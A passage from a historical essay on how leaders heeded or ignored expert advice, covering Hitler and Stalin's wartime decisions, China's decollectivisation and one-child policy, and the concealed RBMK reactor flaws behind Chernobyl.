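The attack on Moscow failed, and in December the Red Army counterattacked, outnumbering the Germans two to one at the points it had chosen. The German field commanders wanted to withdraw before the Soviets surrounded them. Hitler allowed only a few local retreats, pointing out that the army had prepared no positions further back and lacked the fuel, vehicles and horses to move its heavy guns. The front held, and Megargee thinks Hitler's order probably saved the central army group. He considers Hitler's later interference less helpful, though never as rigid or as damaging as the generals claimed.

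Hitler dismissed Brauchitsch that month and took command of the army himself, but kept Halder until the following September. In July 1942 Hitler sent one army group towards Stalingrad and another towards the Caucasus oilfields at the same time. Halder objected that the army was too weak to do both, and most historians agree with him. The two men also quarrelled over whether troops near Moscow could withdraw to a shorter line. By September army intelligence was reporting that the Soviets had lost fewer men than expected that summer and still had usable forces. By Halder's account, Hitler told him when they parted that the general staff needed to learn fanatical faith in the cause.

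Hitler replaced Franz Halder with Kurt Zeitzler, who was younger and more devoted to Hitler. But within two months Zeitzler was also telling him to retreat.

### The Stalingrad airlift

On 19 November 1942 Soviet armies broke through the Romanian troops guarding the German flank near Stalingrad. They soon surrounded about 250,000 men, most of them in the German Sixth Army under Friedrich Paulus. Hitler ordered the army to stay and promised to supply it by air. Hayward's *Stalingrad* (1997) reconstructed the decision from diaries and messages and found that Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, was not the only person to blame. In the popular account, Göring deceived Hitler with a boast.

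Hans Jeschonnek, the air force's chief of staff, made the first promise on 20 November. He told Hitler that aircraft could carry enough supplies, since they had kept 100,000 men alive in a similar pocket at Demyansk the previous winter. He thought the army would be trapped only briefly. The men at Demyansk had needed 300 tonnes a day, and the air force had assigned almost 500 transport planes so that about 150 could fly each day. At the same rate per man, Stalingrad would need 750 tonnes a day, and the Soviet air force was much stronger there.

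The air commanders at the front objected to the airlift immediately. Martin Fiebig, who would have to run it, telephoned Sixth Army on 21 November and said that aircraft could not possibly supply a whole army. His superior, Wolfram von Richthofen, whom Hitler liked and trusted, spent that day telephoning almost every relevant commander. He asked to speak to Hitler, but nobody would put him through. The next day Maximilian von Weichs, the army group commander, reported that even in good weather the available planes could bring only a tenth of what Sixth Army needed.

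Jeschonnek checked his figures and told Hitler that he had spoken too soon. He then learned that the containers in his calculations carried only about two-thirds of their nominal loads, and he asked Göring to pass this on. Göring forbade anyone to tell Hitler, repeated that the air force could do the job, and left for Paris to visit art dealers. He later told a friend that he had felt unable to refuse, because Hitler would have blamed him for losing the army.

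Hitler therefore received some distorted information, but he also rejected accurate information. Zeitzler passed on the front commanders' warnings, and Hitler called those commanders defeatists. He had told the German public in September that nobody would drive his troops out of Stalingrad. The historian Antony Beevor, interviewed in *Leadership at Stalingrad*, says Hitler treated the city as a trophy he could not give up. In February 1943 Hitler admitted to Richthofen that he had promised Sixth Army an airlift himself, without Göring's knowledge.

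Zeitzler left a famous account of calling Göring a liar in front of Hitler and reciting the tonnages that Göring did not know. Most writers place this scene just before the final decision in the early hours of 24 November. Hayward shows that Göring was away until the 27th, so the quarrel probably happened three days after the decision. Erich von Manstein, who commanded the relief force, wrote in his memoirs that Göring was responsible. But on 24 November Manstein himself had told the high command that breaking out was the safest course, though the army could wait for relief if supplies and reinforcements arrived. Hitler valued Manstein's opinion more than anyone's and took this assessment as proof that he was right.

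The advice against the airlift was clearly sound. The planes delivered a little over 100 tonnes a day on average, and the last survivors surrendered on 2 February. Paulus and his five corps commanders also asked to break out, but they were less clearly right. The army was short of fuel, the Soviets held higher ground to the west, and 15,000 sick and wounded men would have had to be left behind. Manstein later argued that the army's long resistance tied down Soviet forces that could otherwise have cut off the Germans in the Caucasus, but he had supported delaying the breakout and so had reason to defend the delay.

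### Fortresses and the last winter

In March 1944 Hitler ordered commanders to hold selected towns in the east as "fortified places", even if they were surrounded. He reasoned that each garrison would block road and rail junctions and tie down more Soviet soldiers than it contained. In May Ernst Busch, who commanded the central army group in Belarus, asked permission to withdraw to a shorter line. Hitler refused, and Busch then enforced the orders strictly. The Soviets attacked in late June. They surrounded several of the towns while their tanks continued west, and in a few weeks the army group lost about 28 divisions. At Vitebsk Hitler eventually let most of the garrison leave but insisted that one division stay behind. The decision came too late, and the Soviets destroyed almost the whole force.

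Historians mostly agree with the generals about these orders. But the army's intelligence branch for the Eastern Front, under Reinhard Gehlen, made an equally serious mistake. It expected the main Soviet attack further south, in Ukraine, and forecast a quiet summer for Busch. Relying on such forecasts, the high command moved much of Busch's armour south. Gehlen's branch had also misjudged where the main Soviet attack would come in November 1942, whereas Hitler had correctly predicted an attack on the Romanians.

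Gehlen was right the following winter, when he warned that the Soviets would attack across the Vistula in Poland in mid-January 1945 with eleven times as many infantry as the Germans, seven times as many tanks and twenty times as many guns. Heinz Guderian, by then the army's chief of staff, took these figures to Hitler and asked for troops from the west and the Baltic coast. According to Guderian's memoirs, Hitler said that whoever had produced the estimates belonged in a lunatic asylum, and Guderian replied that in that case he belonged there too. The Soviets attacked on 12 January and had reached the Oder, about 70 kilometres from Berlin, by the end of the month.

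Gehlen overstated the Soviet advantage on the Vistula, which later counts put at between five and six to one in both men and tanks. His warning was still far more accurate than Hitler's belief that the Soviets were bluffing. More German divisions would probably have slowed the advance, though by then no advice could have saved Germany from defeat. Guderian's account of the argument also helped protect Gehlen's reputation after the war, when he built up West Germany's intelligence service with American money.

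### The warnings to Stalin

Stalin most famously refused advice before the German invasion of 22 June 1941. By one count that Steury cites, he received 87 credible warnings. In April, two Soviet agents in Berlin, one at air force headquarters and one in the economics ministry, reported that Germany had firmly decided to attack. Winston Churchill also sent a warning. German aircraft flew deep into Soviet territory to take photographs, and Soviet intelligence counted the divisions gathering at the border. The Presidential Library's *June (before June 22)* lists an agent's cable of 20 June from Sofia that gave the likely date of the attack as the 21st or 22nd.

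These warnings arrived among many that were wrong. By the eve of the invasion, agents had named at least fourteen dates for the attack, and nearly all of them had passed, according to Weapons and Warfare. German intelligence also fed false stories to people it suspected of spying for Moscow. The historian Stephen Kotkin describes two of them in a Hoover Institution (2018) interview. One was that the troops were preparing to attack the British in the Middle East, and the other was that Hitler was using them to blackmail Stalin into handing over Ukraine. Stalin believed the second story, so he expected an ultimatum before any attack. Agents often mixed such stories with accurate information, and when Stalin recognised something false, he distrusted the rest of the report.

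Stalin also had reason to suspect the British. Roberts (2018), in *Stalin, Trump, and the Politics of Narcissism*, notes that Britain was trying to draw him into the war. After Hitler's deputy, Rudolf Hess, flew to Scotland in May, the British spread rumours that Hess was seeking an alliance against the Soviet Union. When they later warned Stalin about the invasion, he did not believe them.

Soviet military intelligence made the evidence harder to interpret. Its former head, Ivan Proskurov, had insisted on telling Stalin the truth. Stalin dismissed him in 1940, and the secret police shot him in October 1941. His successor, Filipp Golikov, wrote in March 1941 that reports that war was unavoidable that spring had to be disinformation from British or German intelligence. Hill (2010) points out in *Offense, Defence or the Worst of Both Worlds* that by 5 May Golikov was reporting 103 to 107 German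 divisions facing the Soviet Union and expected more. Like Kraval', he gave an accurate number but steered his reader away from what it meant. HistoryNet adds that some officials withheld reports or altered them to suit Stalin's beliefs.

The civilian intelligence service gave a blunter warning. On 17 June its foreign chief, Pavel Fitin, discussed with Stalin a report from the source at German air force headquarters, who said that preparations were complete. Stalin wrote on the report that the source was a "disinformer" and told the minister, in obscene terms, to send him back to his mother. In recollections published in Espionage History Archive's *Soviet Intelligence in World War II* (2015), Fitin says he spent the next few days wondering whether the report might be false.

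Historians disagree about how far this was Stalin's fault. David Murphy's book documents how good the intelligence was, and Steury, who reviewed it, holds Stalin alone responsible for ignoring the warnings. Roberts replies that Stalin never stopped the flow of unwelcome reports. Stalin moved troops west during the spring, and late on 21 June he approved an order warning that the Germans might attack within two days. In Roberts's view, Stalin thought that misjudging the date would not be disastrous, because he and his generals were confident that the frontier would hold until the Red Army counter-attacked. This shared confidence helps to explain why the first weeks went so badly, since an earlier alert would not have corrected a bad plan. But it does not excuse Stalin for treating alarming reports as lies while taking Hitler's reassurances seriously.

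Some of the advice Stalin received that spring was also dangerous. In May Georgy Zhukov, then chief of the general staff, and the defence commissar, Semyon Timoshenko, drew up a plan to attack the German armies before they were ready. Stalin was probably right not to use it, because Soviet mechanised units were badly under strength and the supporting troops were too far back to exploit a success. Zhukov left the plan out of even the full version of his memoirs. Hill suspects that he and others also exaggerated how firmly they had contradicted Stalin.

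### How Stalin changed

Stalin kept overruling his generals for the first year of the war. In late July 1941 Zhukov advised him to give up Kiev before the Germans surrounded it. Stalin angrily removed him as chief of staff, as Hollingsworth recounts in The Spectator. This account relies heavily on Zhukov's memoirs, but the Germans did surround Kiev in September, much as he said he had feared. Hitler was right to overrule his own generals about Kiev partly because Stalin had refused to give up the city.

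That autumn Stalin did accept intelligence that Japan would not attack. He sent Siberian divisions to Moscow, where they helped drive the Germans back. But the news was welcome, so his accepting it is weak evidence that he had become more open to advice. In January 1942 he widened the counter-offensive from Moscow to the whole front, although the Red Army was too weak to win everywhere at once.

On 12 May 1942 Stalin launched an offensive near Kharkov. The Germans cut off the attacking armies and took more than 200,000 prisoners. *Stalin war lord* calls this another demonstration of his incompetence as a commander, but his advisers had been divided. The general staff had doubts, while Timoshenko, now commanding in the area, had asked for an even larger attack. Nikita Khrushchev, the senior party official at Timoshenko's headquarters, later claimed that he had begged Stalin to stop the offensive,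 but Zhukov remembered reassuring reports from Khrushchev's headquarters. *Prelude to Fall Blau* argues that the easy victory also misled Hitler into believing that the Red Army was beaten.

That summer Stalin made Aleksandr Vasilevsky chief of the general staff and Zhukov deputy supreme commander. They planned the counter-offensive at Stalingrad, and Zhukov persuaded Stalin to delay it by ten days because supplies were late. The Russian archivist Kirill Anderson says in *Stalin and his generals* that Stalin learned to hear differing opinions before reaching his own conclusion. Some officers still softened their reports, because Stalin might accuse anyone who brought bad news of spreading panic.

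In the spring of 1943 Stalin and Hitler each had to decide whether to attack first around the city of Kursk, where the Soviet line bulged westward. The Germans were likely to attack the bulge from both sides. On 8 April Zhukov proposed to let them attack first and wear out their tanks against prepared defences. Stalin asked whether he was sure that Soviet troops could withstand a German summer offensive, which they had never done. He also asked two commanders on the spot for their views, and on 12 April, after meeting Zhukov, Vasilevsky and Vasilevsky's deputy, he agreed.

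Three weeks later Hitler met his own generals in Munich. They disagreed about the attack, and Walter Model, who was to lead its northern half, had written that his forces were inadequate. Weapons and Warfare reports that they also discussed waiting for the Soviets to attack and then striking back. Hitler rejected the idea as "too passive". The German offensive began on 5 July, stalled almost at once in the north and lost momentum in the south within a week.

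Much of the evidence that Stalin learned to listen to his generals comes from their own memoirs. Zhukov wrote that Stalin began to give his ideas "more heed" as Zhukov grew bolder. These memoirs are as self-serving as the German ones, but the evidence for the decision at Kursk does not depend on them, because Zhukov's written proposal survives and the armies did dig in.

### Why one ruler learned

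Fear of losing power cannot explain the difference by itself. Hitler had as much to lose as Stalin, and he listened less as defeat came closer.

Hitler and Stalin learned different things from their early results, and Hitler's taught him to trust himself. Many German generals had doubted that Germany could defeat France in 1940, opposed the turn to Kiev and wanted to retreat from Moscow. Each time, Hitler felt that events had proved him right. Hayward writes that Hitler believed his "iron will" had saved the eastern armies in the first winter and would do so again at Stalingrad. Stalin's worst decisions, by contrast, failed within weeks or months, at a time when he could not risk many more.

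By 1943, Stalin's advisers could also show him how to win, while honest advice to Hitler increasingly meant an orderly retreat towards a defeat he would not survive. Hitler therefore had less to gain from believing it. Bénabou's model predicts that people will ignore such news. It explains Stalingrad less well, because in November 1942 Hitler might still have saved an army by listening.

Two cases can't show which of these explanations matters most, since the men also differed in temperament, ideology and luck. Knowing how the war ended also makes Hitler's earlier decisions look worse than they did at the time, and Stalin's look better. Stalin's behaviour after the war provides some evidence, because it shows the same ruler when he needed his experts less. In 1948 he backed Lysenko even though he had read about the failed harvests, so whatever he had learned about listening to his generals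 did not make him listen to biologists.

Trust probably mattered too. Hitler had long suspected his officers of disloyalty, and in July 1944 some of them tried to kill him with a bomb. Stalin had purged his officer corps before the war, which did the army great harm but left few men who could threaten him. In Egorov and Sonin's terms, he could risk having abler advisers while the Germans were the greater danger. In 1946, with the Germans beaten, he accused Zhukov of taking too much credit for the victories and sent him to command the Odessa military district.

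## What made leaders reverse: China's return to household farming

China's leaders considered letting peasant families farm for themselves in 1962 and again around 1980, with much the same arguments each time. Mao refused in 1962, but the second time *household farming* replaced collective farming within about four years. Under household farming, the village still owns the land, and each family farms a contracted share of it and keeps what it grows above a quota.

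### The attempt that Mao stopped

In the spring of 1961, while people were still starving, Zeng Xisheng, the party leader in Anhui province, began assigning fields to individual households. He had been one of the keenest supporters of the Great Leap, and few provinces had lost a larger share of their people to the famine than Anhui. Mao let him try the scheme, and by the end of the year most of Anhui's villages were using it. Deng Zihui, the vice-premier who had long warned against rushing peasants into collectives, recommended the scheme to Liu Shaoqi.

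Deng Xiaoping, then the party's general secretary, supported household farming in a talk to the Communist Youth League on 7 July 1962. The harvest had fallen from 195 million tonnes in 1957 to 145 million in 1961. In *Restore Agricultural Production*, Deng (1962) estimated that more than 20 per cent of production teams, the village-sized groups that farmed together, had already set quotas for each household in some form. He suggested letting peasants choose whatever arrangement grew the most food, "legalizing illegal practices as necessary". He quoted a Sichuan proverb that a cat's colour does not matter if it catches mice.

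Mao condemned household contracting at a party conference that August, and officials began forcing families back into collective work. Deng Zihui lost his influence over farming. Mao objected to the system itself. According to *Demystifying the complexity of institutional change* (Meng, 2025), he saw farming by families as the capitalist road and farming by production teams as the socialist one. Deng Xiaoping had offered advice on how to grow more grain, but Mao took it as a challenge to the purpose the grain was supposed to serve. The worst of the famine was over, so Mao could refuse the advice at less risk, although grain output was still far below its 1957 level.

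### Secret contracts in Anhui

Mao died in September 1976. His successor, Hua Guofeng, promised to uphold whatever Mao had decided and kept promoting Dazhai, a collective village that Mao had held up as a model. In 1977 Wan Li, a close ally of Deng Xiaoping, took charge of Anhui. The legal scholar Gaofeng Meng recounts in *Introduction of the Household Responsibility System in Contemporary China* (2024) that Wan toured the countryside and was shocked by its poverty. When an official said local peasants had a habit of begging, Wan interrupted to say that nobody would beg if they had grain to eat. He soon gave villages more say over their own farming. When Beijing summoned provincial leaders to a meeting about Dazhai, he sent a deputy with instructions to listen and say nothing.

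In May 1978 a national newspaper argued that practice is the only test of truth. Deng and his allies used the slogan against Hua, because judging policies by their results meant that Mao could have been wrong. The slogan also made it acceptable to defend household farming, which was still banned, by pointing to good harvests.

Anhui had a severe drought that year. Wan's government "lent" families any land the collectives could not sow and took none of the grain they grew there. When the party secretary of one district asked villagers how to do this, someone answered, "Just do what we did in 1961." The district's grain output doubled the following year.

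That December, in the village of Xiaogang, the heads of 18 households secretly divided all the collective's land and promised to meet the state's quota. The team's leaders accepted that they might go to prison or be executed, and the others agreed to raise their children to the age of 18. The paper they signed is now in a national museum, though some writers doubt that it is the original. According to a county official's report, Xiaogang produced about 66 tonnes of grain in 1979, as much as it had from 1966 to 1970 combined.

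The commune's party secretary soon learned the secret, withheld seed and fertiliser, and told the county. But the county secretary, Chen Tingyuan, let the villagers continue, reasoning that one team among more than three thousand could do little harm. He changed his mind when neighbouring teams copied them, but he also passed the favourable report to Wan. The prefecture's leader gave Xiaogang three years to experiment. In January 1980 Wan visited, saw the stored grain and gave it five years. Officials at these levels had hidden hunger from their superiors during the Great Leap, but they now had a superior who would protect them if they told him that breaking the rules had worked.

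National policy lagged well behind. A Central Committee meeting in December 1978 made Deng the dominant leader, but its draft decision on agriculture still forbade dividing the land and contracting production to households. The final version, in September 1979, allowed exceptions only for some specialised work and for isolated homes in the mountains. Between the two versions, the *People's Daily* printed a letter attacking even contracts with small groups of families. Wan telephoned his prefectures and counties and told them to carry on.

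### How the exception became the rule

Early in 1980 Deng's allies replaced Hua's in the top leadership, and Wan became the vice-premier in charge of agriculture. On 31 May Deng praised the results in two Anhui counties, one of which included Xiaogang. Wan later said that opponents could still have suppressed household farming that spring if Deng had not spoken.

Even then, provincial leaders argued fiercely about household farming at a meeting in September. Yang Yichen of Heilongjiang, a northern province with plenty of land and many tractors, thought more machinery would solve the collectives' problems. The leader of Guizhou, one of the poorest provinces, wanted to let families farm on their own. Du Runsheng, a senior agricultural official, brought field research to the meeting and drafted a compromise. The resulting Document No. 75 allowed household contracting in poor areas and said it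 would not take them off the socialist path.

In 1981 Du organised a survey of 15 provinces, which found that most people knew the system's advantages but many still worried that it was capitalist. Document No. 1 of 1982 settled the question by declaring household contracts part of the socialist collective economy. Sun and Chen, in *Measuring the Effects of Decollectivization on China's Agricultural Growth*, report that 1 per cent of production teams had adopted household farming by the end of 1979 and 98 per cent by the end of 1983.

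### How much more food did it produce?

Farm output grew by 7.7 per cent a year between 1978 and 1984, compared with 2.9 per cent over the previous quarter-century. *Rural Reforms and Agricultural Growth in China* (Justin Lin, 1992) attributed about half of the growth to the end of collective farming. Provinces changed over at different speeds, which let Lin separate the effect of household farming from the effects of nationwide changes.

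One such change came in 1979, when the state raised the average price it paid for crops by 22 per cent. Better seeds spread, and Gao (2017) points out that the use of chemical fertiliser and other modern inputs, which had been growing since the 1960s, kept rising throughout the reform. Some of the recorded growth may also not have been real, if villages had been hiding grain from the collectors and now stopped. Other estimates of the reform's contribution are mostly lower than Lin's, although they measure different things. One attributes 27 per cent of output growth to changes in institutions, and another 30 per cent of the growth in rice yields. Bramall found that Sichuan counties that gave up collective farming early did no better than those that gave it up late.

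The most damaging criticism concerns timing. Lin compared each year's harvest with the share of teams using household farming at the end of that year, so a village that had a good collective harvest and then divided its land counted as a success for household farming. When Zhun Xu used the previous year's share instead, the estimated effect of household farming disappeared. But that measure has the opposite error, because a village that divided its land in the spring and farmed by household all summer counts as collective.

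Sun and Chen tried to avoid both problems by using earlier bad weather to predict which provinces would switch to household farming, and found a larger effect than the simpler method. Their result holds only if one year's weather affects the next year's harvest solely by changing how people farm, which is doubtful because a drought can leave reservoirs empty. Household farming probably raised output substantially, but Lin's figure of a half is less certain than its fame suggests.

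Leaders in 1980 had much rougher evidence. Meng cites figures showing that output rose by 30 to 50 per cent where households had contracts and did not change where farming stayed collective. Most of the villages with contracts were poor and had chosen to change, and some were recovering from drought, so the figures exaggerate what other places could expect. But the figures were still good evidence against the fear that dividing the land would ruin the harvest.

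### Why the second attempt succeeded

Mao's death mattered more than any new information. Deng had supported household contracting in 1962, so nobody needed to convince him that it might work. But a change of ruler was not enough, because Hua kept Mao's policy and the 1978 meeting that brought Deng to power kept the ban. Deng spoke publicly for the contracts only after two harvests had shown good results. Those results made it safer for him to speak and helped win over colleagues. Bo Yibo, another vice-premier, admitted that he had first accepted household farming as a stopgap and later realised that old conventions had limited his thinking.

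The party also needed results more than it had under Mao. Meng argues that leaders without Mao's personal authority had to justify their rule by improving people's lives. This fits the view that rulers listen when their power depends on results, but it does not explain why Anhui moved before other provinces whose leaders were under the same pressure. Wan's willingness to take risks partly explains why Anhui moved first. Du found wording that let opponents give way without admitting that collective farming had been a mistake. He could hardly have done this under Mao, who would have rejected the policy whatever it was called.

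### Did the famine make people give up collective farming?

In *Calamity and Reform in China*, the political scientist Dali Yang (1996) argues that the Great Leap famine gave people the motive to dismantle the collectives two decades later. If so, the provinces that suffered most should have moved away from collective farming sooner. Yang compared provinces' famine death rates with how collective their farming was in 1979 and 1981, measured by the share of villages that pooled their income in the brigade, a unit larger than the production team. He allowed for differences in income and in distance from Beijing, since officials near the capital might follow its politics more closely. Provinces with more famine deaths had a smaller share of villages pooling income this way.

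The test covers fewer than thirty provinces. Income pooling at the brigade level is an indirect measure of collective farming, because a province could have little of it and still farm collectively in smaller teams. The provinces hit hardest by the famine included some of the poorest, such as Anhui, Gansu and Guizhou, and the government allowed household farming in poor areas first. Controlling for income only partly separates the effect of the famine from that of poverty. Provincial averages also can't show whether it was peasants or officials who remembered the famine and acted on it.

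A later study, Bai and Kung's *The shaping of an institutional choice* (2014), supports Yang's argument with a more direct measure. It examines how fast provinces abandoned collective farming between 1978 and 1984. Bad weather generally strengthened the collectives, probably because they could organise irrigation, but weakened them in provinces where the famine had been severe. People there may have trusted collectives less to feed them in a crisis. Anhui had both a severe famine and a severe drought, and its villagers remembered what had worked in 1961.

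### Advice from foreign economists

The reformers next had to decide what to do about industry and prices, but few of them had studied how a market economy works. They sent delegations abroad and invited foreign economists to China. LSE's *Book Review* (2017), discussing Julian Gewirtz's history of these exchanges, explains that if practice was the test of truth, the reformers needed to see how other countries had grown rich.

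The best-known meeting began on 2 September 1985 aboard the *Bashan*, a cruise ship on the Yangtze. A research body under the state commission for economic reform sponsored it, and the World Bank invited the foreign guests, according to Caixin Global's *How the Compass Used to Steer China's Reforms First Took Form* (2018). The guests included James Tobin, an American Nobel laureate, and János Kornai, a Hungarian who had studied the failures of socialist economies from the inside. Tobin's subject was so unfamiliar that his interpreter burst into tears. Two participants then invented a Chinese term for "macroeconomic management", according to Chinese PEN's *Western economists and China's rise*.

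Kornai warned that a government could stop giving factories orders and still control them through subsidies and favours. He recommended real markets, which the state would steer with broad tools such as taxes and interest rates. In *The lasting influence of "Kornai fever" in China*, Batson (2017) says this advice helped reformers who no longer wanted a planned economy but were afraid of leaving everything to the market. Kornai found it strange that China had listened to him when his own small country mostly had not.

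The government did not publicise the foreigners' part in the reforms. Gewirtz (2017) writes in *Unlikely Partners* that the government presented the reforms as the party's achievement alone. This is a mild case of suppressed information, since the leaders used the advice but concealed where some of it came from.

China's leaders rejected advice about their own hold on power. In 1979, soon after the campaign to make practice the test of truth, the police arrested Wei Jingsheng, an electrician who had called for democracy and warned that Deng could become a dictator. A court sentenced him to 15 years in prison. Zhao Ziyang, who as premier had brought in many of the foreign economists, opposed using the army against protesters in 1989. He spent the rest of his life under house arrest, and official histories left him out, as the Star Tribune's *Unlikely Partners* notes. Many Westerners had hoped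 economic reform would make China freer. Kornai later told the NPR reporter Emily Feng that he had made a terrible mistake.

### The one-child policy

In 1980 the same leaders adopted another policy with expert support, limiting most couples to one child. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, in *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One-Child Policy* (2003), traces the policy's central ideas to Western science, though outsiders often blame communist ideology for it. Its main scientific advocate was Song Jian, who designed missile control systems. Greenhalgh's *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) describes how he adapted the work of the Club of Rome, which had predicted disaster if the world's population and economy kept growing.

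Song's team used mathematics from missile guidance to project China's population a century ahead. China already had nearly a billion people, but the team concluded that it could support at most 700 million by about 2080, and that women would need to have close to one child each to reach that figure. The team had computers and the prestige of weapons science, which few social scientists could match. But China had no reliable population data at the time, and the equations ignored how peasant families would react. According to Marketplace (2010), the critic Liang Zhongtang raised the issue of peasant families in key meetings and lost.

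Song may have had less influence than this suggests. Whyte, Wang and Cai note in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (2015) that leaders were already considering a one-child limit in 1978 because they wanted income per person to rise faster. On that reading, they chose the experts whose numbers supported what they already meant to do. The limit was also much less necessary than they believed. Births per woman had already fallen from nearly six around 1970 to about 2.7 by the end of the decade, under an earlier and often coercive campaign that allowed two or three children.

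Doctors and officials carried out 20.7 million sterilisations and 14.4 million abortions in 1983, but fertility fluctuated for most of the decade without a lasting fall. From 1984 the government let many rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl, but it kept the one-child policy.

In 1985, Liang got permission to test a two-child rule in Yicheng, a county in Shanxi province. The county's population grew no faster than the country's, so Yicheng provided local evidence for the rule, as Xiaogang had for household farming. The government did not extend the rule to the rest of China. Xiaogang's success had been visible after a single harvest, which fed the people who took part, while Yicheng's took years to appear. Population officials had also built careers on enforcing the stricter policy.

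Enforcing the birth limit also made birth figures harder to trust. Officials could be denied promotion if too many babies were born in their area, which gave them a reason to hide births, much as officials in 1958 had exaggerated harvests. When the 2000 census found only about 1.2 children per woman, the population commission attributed much of the fall to hidden births and used a figure of about 1.8. From 2004, demographers who thought fertility really was very low formally urged the government to relax the limit.

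The commission defended the policy by saying it had prevented 400 million births. Whyte and colleagues traced this number to a study that drew a straight line through birth rates from 1950 to 1970 and extended it. For 1998, the line gave 28 births per thousand people, while 16 countries with similar birth rates in 1970 and no compulsory limits had averaged 22. The study estimated 338 million prevented births from 1970 to 1998. Over the following decade, the figure grew to 400 million and the starting date moved to 1980, so the one-child policy got credit for births that the earlier campaign had prevented.

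Experts had helped to start the one-child policy, and for more than a decade other experts could not persuade the government to end it. A village that regretted dividing its land could have pooled it again the next year, but ending the one-child policy could not give families the children they had been forbidden to have. The government announced in October 2015 that all couples could have two children, and it raised the limit to three in 2021. China's population began to shrink in 2022.

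## Concealed failure and reform: Chernobyl and glasnost

Mikhail Gorbachev is supposed to have learned from a disaster, whereas China's reformers won their argument by pointing to good harvests. On 26 April 1986, thirteen months after he became Soviet leader, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Ukraine. Gorbachev later said the accident made *glasnost*, his policy of openness in public life, go much further. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) quotes him as saying that the accident "opened the possibility of much greater freedom of expression". If he was right, this is a rare case of a ruler who learned that officials had deceived him and responded by letting more people speak.

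### How the reactor could run away

A reactor splits uranium atoms with neutrons, and each split atom releases more neutrons that can split others. Slow neutrons split uranium best, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down. In most nuclear power stations, the cooling water is also the moderator. If the water boils away, the neutrons stay fast and the reaction dies down.

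The Chernobyl reactors, a type called the RBMK, used graphite as the moderator, which slows neutrons, and water as the coolant. According to the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors*, no other power reactors combine the two. The water mostly absorbed neutrons. When it turned to steam, it absorbed fewer, while the graphite kept slowing the rest, so the power rose. Higher power made more steam, which raised the power again.

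The strength of this effect depended on the state of the reactor. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a review by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers, reports that losing all the water would have slowed the reaction in a reactor with fresh fuel. With older fuel, it would have boosted the reaction by four to five times the amount needed for power to run away almost instantly. The effect was also stronger when few control rods were in the reactor. The design documents had stated that steam would reduce power with both fresh and older fuel.

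Control rods contain a material that absorbs neutrons, so lowering them should stop the reaction. Most RBMK rods also had graphite hanging below the absorber, which kept water out of the channel when the absorber was raised. When a rod was fully raised, its graphite hung in the middle of the reactor, above 1.25 metres of water. As the rod moved down, the graphite pushed this water out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction at the bottom of the reactor sped up before the absorber arrived. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

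On the night of the accident, staff were testing whether a turbine that had lost its steam could power the cooling pumps while it slowed down. The reactor's power had fallen almost to zero, and they had raised nearly all the control rods to restore some of it. Thirty-six seconds into the test, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button to lower the rods. Alarms for rising power went off three seconds later, and the reactor exploded within moments. The IAEA's advisers could not be certain what started the surge, but they thought the descending rods had probably been decisive.

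### Warnings before the accident

Engineers had known about both faults for years. On 30 November 1975 an accident at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, released radioactive material. Officials blamed a badly made fuel channel. The reactor belonged to the secretive Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which also made the country's nuclear weapons. In 1976 the Kurchatov Institute, the RBMK's scientific adviser, called for an additional, faster shutdown system. The ministry's commission recommended only more calculations to test whether the existing system was adequate. A later Soviet inquiry, which the IAEA published with its review, concluded that the commission had understood that the design was at fault. Nobody built the faster system or told the people running other RBMKs what had happened.

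The operators did get a new rule requiring them to shut down the reactor if the rods left in it fell below the equivalent of 15. Like the census total that Kraval' sent to Stalin, the rule came without an explanation. Nuclear Engineering International reports that staff at Chernobyl and elsewhere thought it was there to help them spread power evenly through the reactor. They did not know that breaking it made steam more dangerous. On the night of the accident, the Chernobyl operators were down to the equivalent of about eight rods.

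Late in 1983, engineers starting up a new RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania found that lowering the control rods could raise the reactor's power. Others found the same thing that winter at Chernobyl's fourth reactor, which later exploded. The RBMK's scientific supervisors called the effect extremely dangerous. Its chief designer told every RBMK station that he planned to limit how many rods operators could raise completely, but the limit never became a rule, and the Soviet inquiry thought it would have been too weak. Most of the experts who knew about the fault believed that the conditions in which it mattered would never occur, and fear does not seem to have been what stopped the warning.

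The KGB, the secret police, also sent warnings. In February 1979 its chairman, Yuri Andropov, told the party's Central Committee that builders at Chernobyl's second reactor had set pillars up to 100 mm out of line and left gaps in the foundations (KGB, 1979). A Central Committee department produced its own report on the defects a month later, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *List of Reports about the Chernobyl Atomic Energy Station* (1986). *Information about Several Problems in the Use of Atomic Energy Stations*, by a KGB officer in Moscow (Samoilov, 1983), ranked Chernobyl among the three most dangerous stations in the country. The next year another officer asked the KGB's local office to have specialists examine Chernobyl's first two reactors and report back (Turko, 1984, *Report from Colonel M.A. Turko*).

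LB.ua's *Purely Soviet (self-)destruction* (2026) criticizes the KGB for reporting construction defects to the party and not to the ministry or to specialists. That was a weakness, but the warnings were less prophetic than they now look, because none of them mentioned the fault in the control rods. Andropov was worried about concrete, and the other two officers mainly about burst pipes and the lack of a protective shell.

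One public critic was Nikolai Dollezhal, whose institute had designed the RBMK. In 1979 he objected in the party journal *Kommunist* to building nuclear stations near cities. Officials called him incompetent and humiliated him in front of foreign journalists. He had not criticised the reactor itself, but few engineers can have wanted to do so after that. The prestige of the bomb, which had once helped physicists resist ideological attacks, now helped protect their reactor from criticism.

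### What Gorbachev heard

Gorbachev remembered being told by telephone at five o'clock that morning that there had been an accident and a fire but that the reactor was intact. The energy ministry's first report to the party leadership supports his account. It said that the reactor was cooling and that nobody needed to be evacuated. The report appears in *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), a collection from the National Security Archive, an American group that publishes declassified records. Buses did not start taking people out of Pripyat, the station's town of about 45,000, until the afternoon of 27 April, some 36 hours after the explosion.

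On the 28th the Politburo discussed what to tell the public. In the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986), Gorbachev calls for a quick statement, and several colleagues agree. Andrei Gromyko, foreign minister for many years, wanted wording that would not cause panic. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, pointed out that the Americans would notice the radioactive cloud anyway. Swedish scientists had already detected it. That evening Soviet television broadcast a few sentences saying that an accident had damaged a reactor and that the government was helping the injured, but giving no advice on avoiding radiation.

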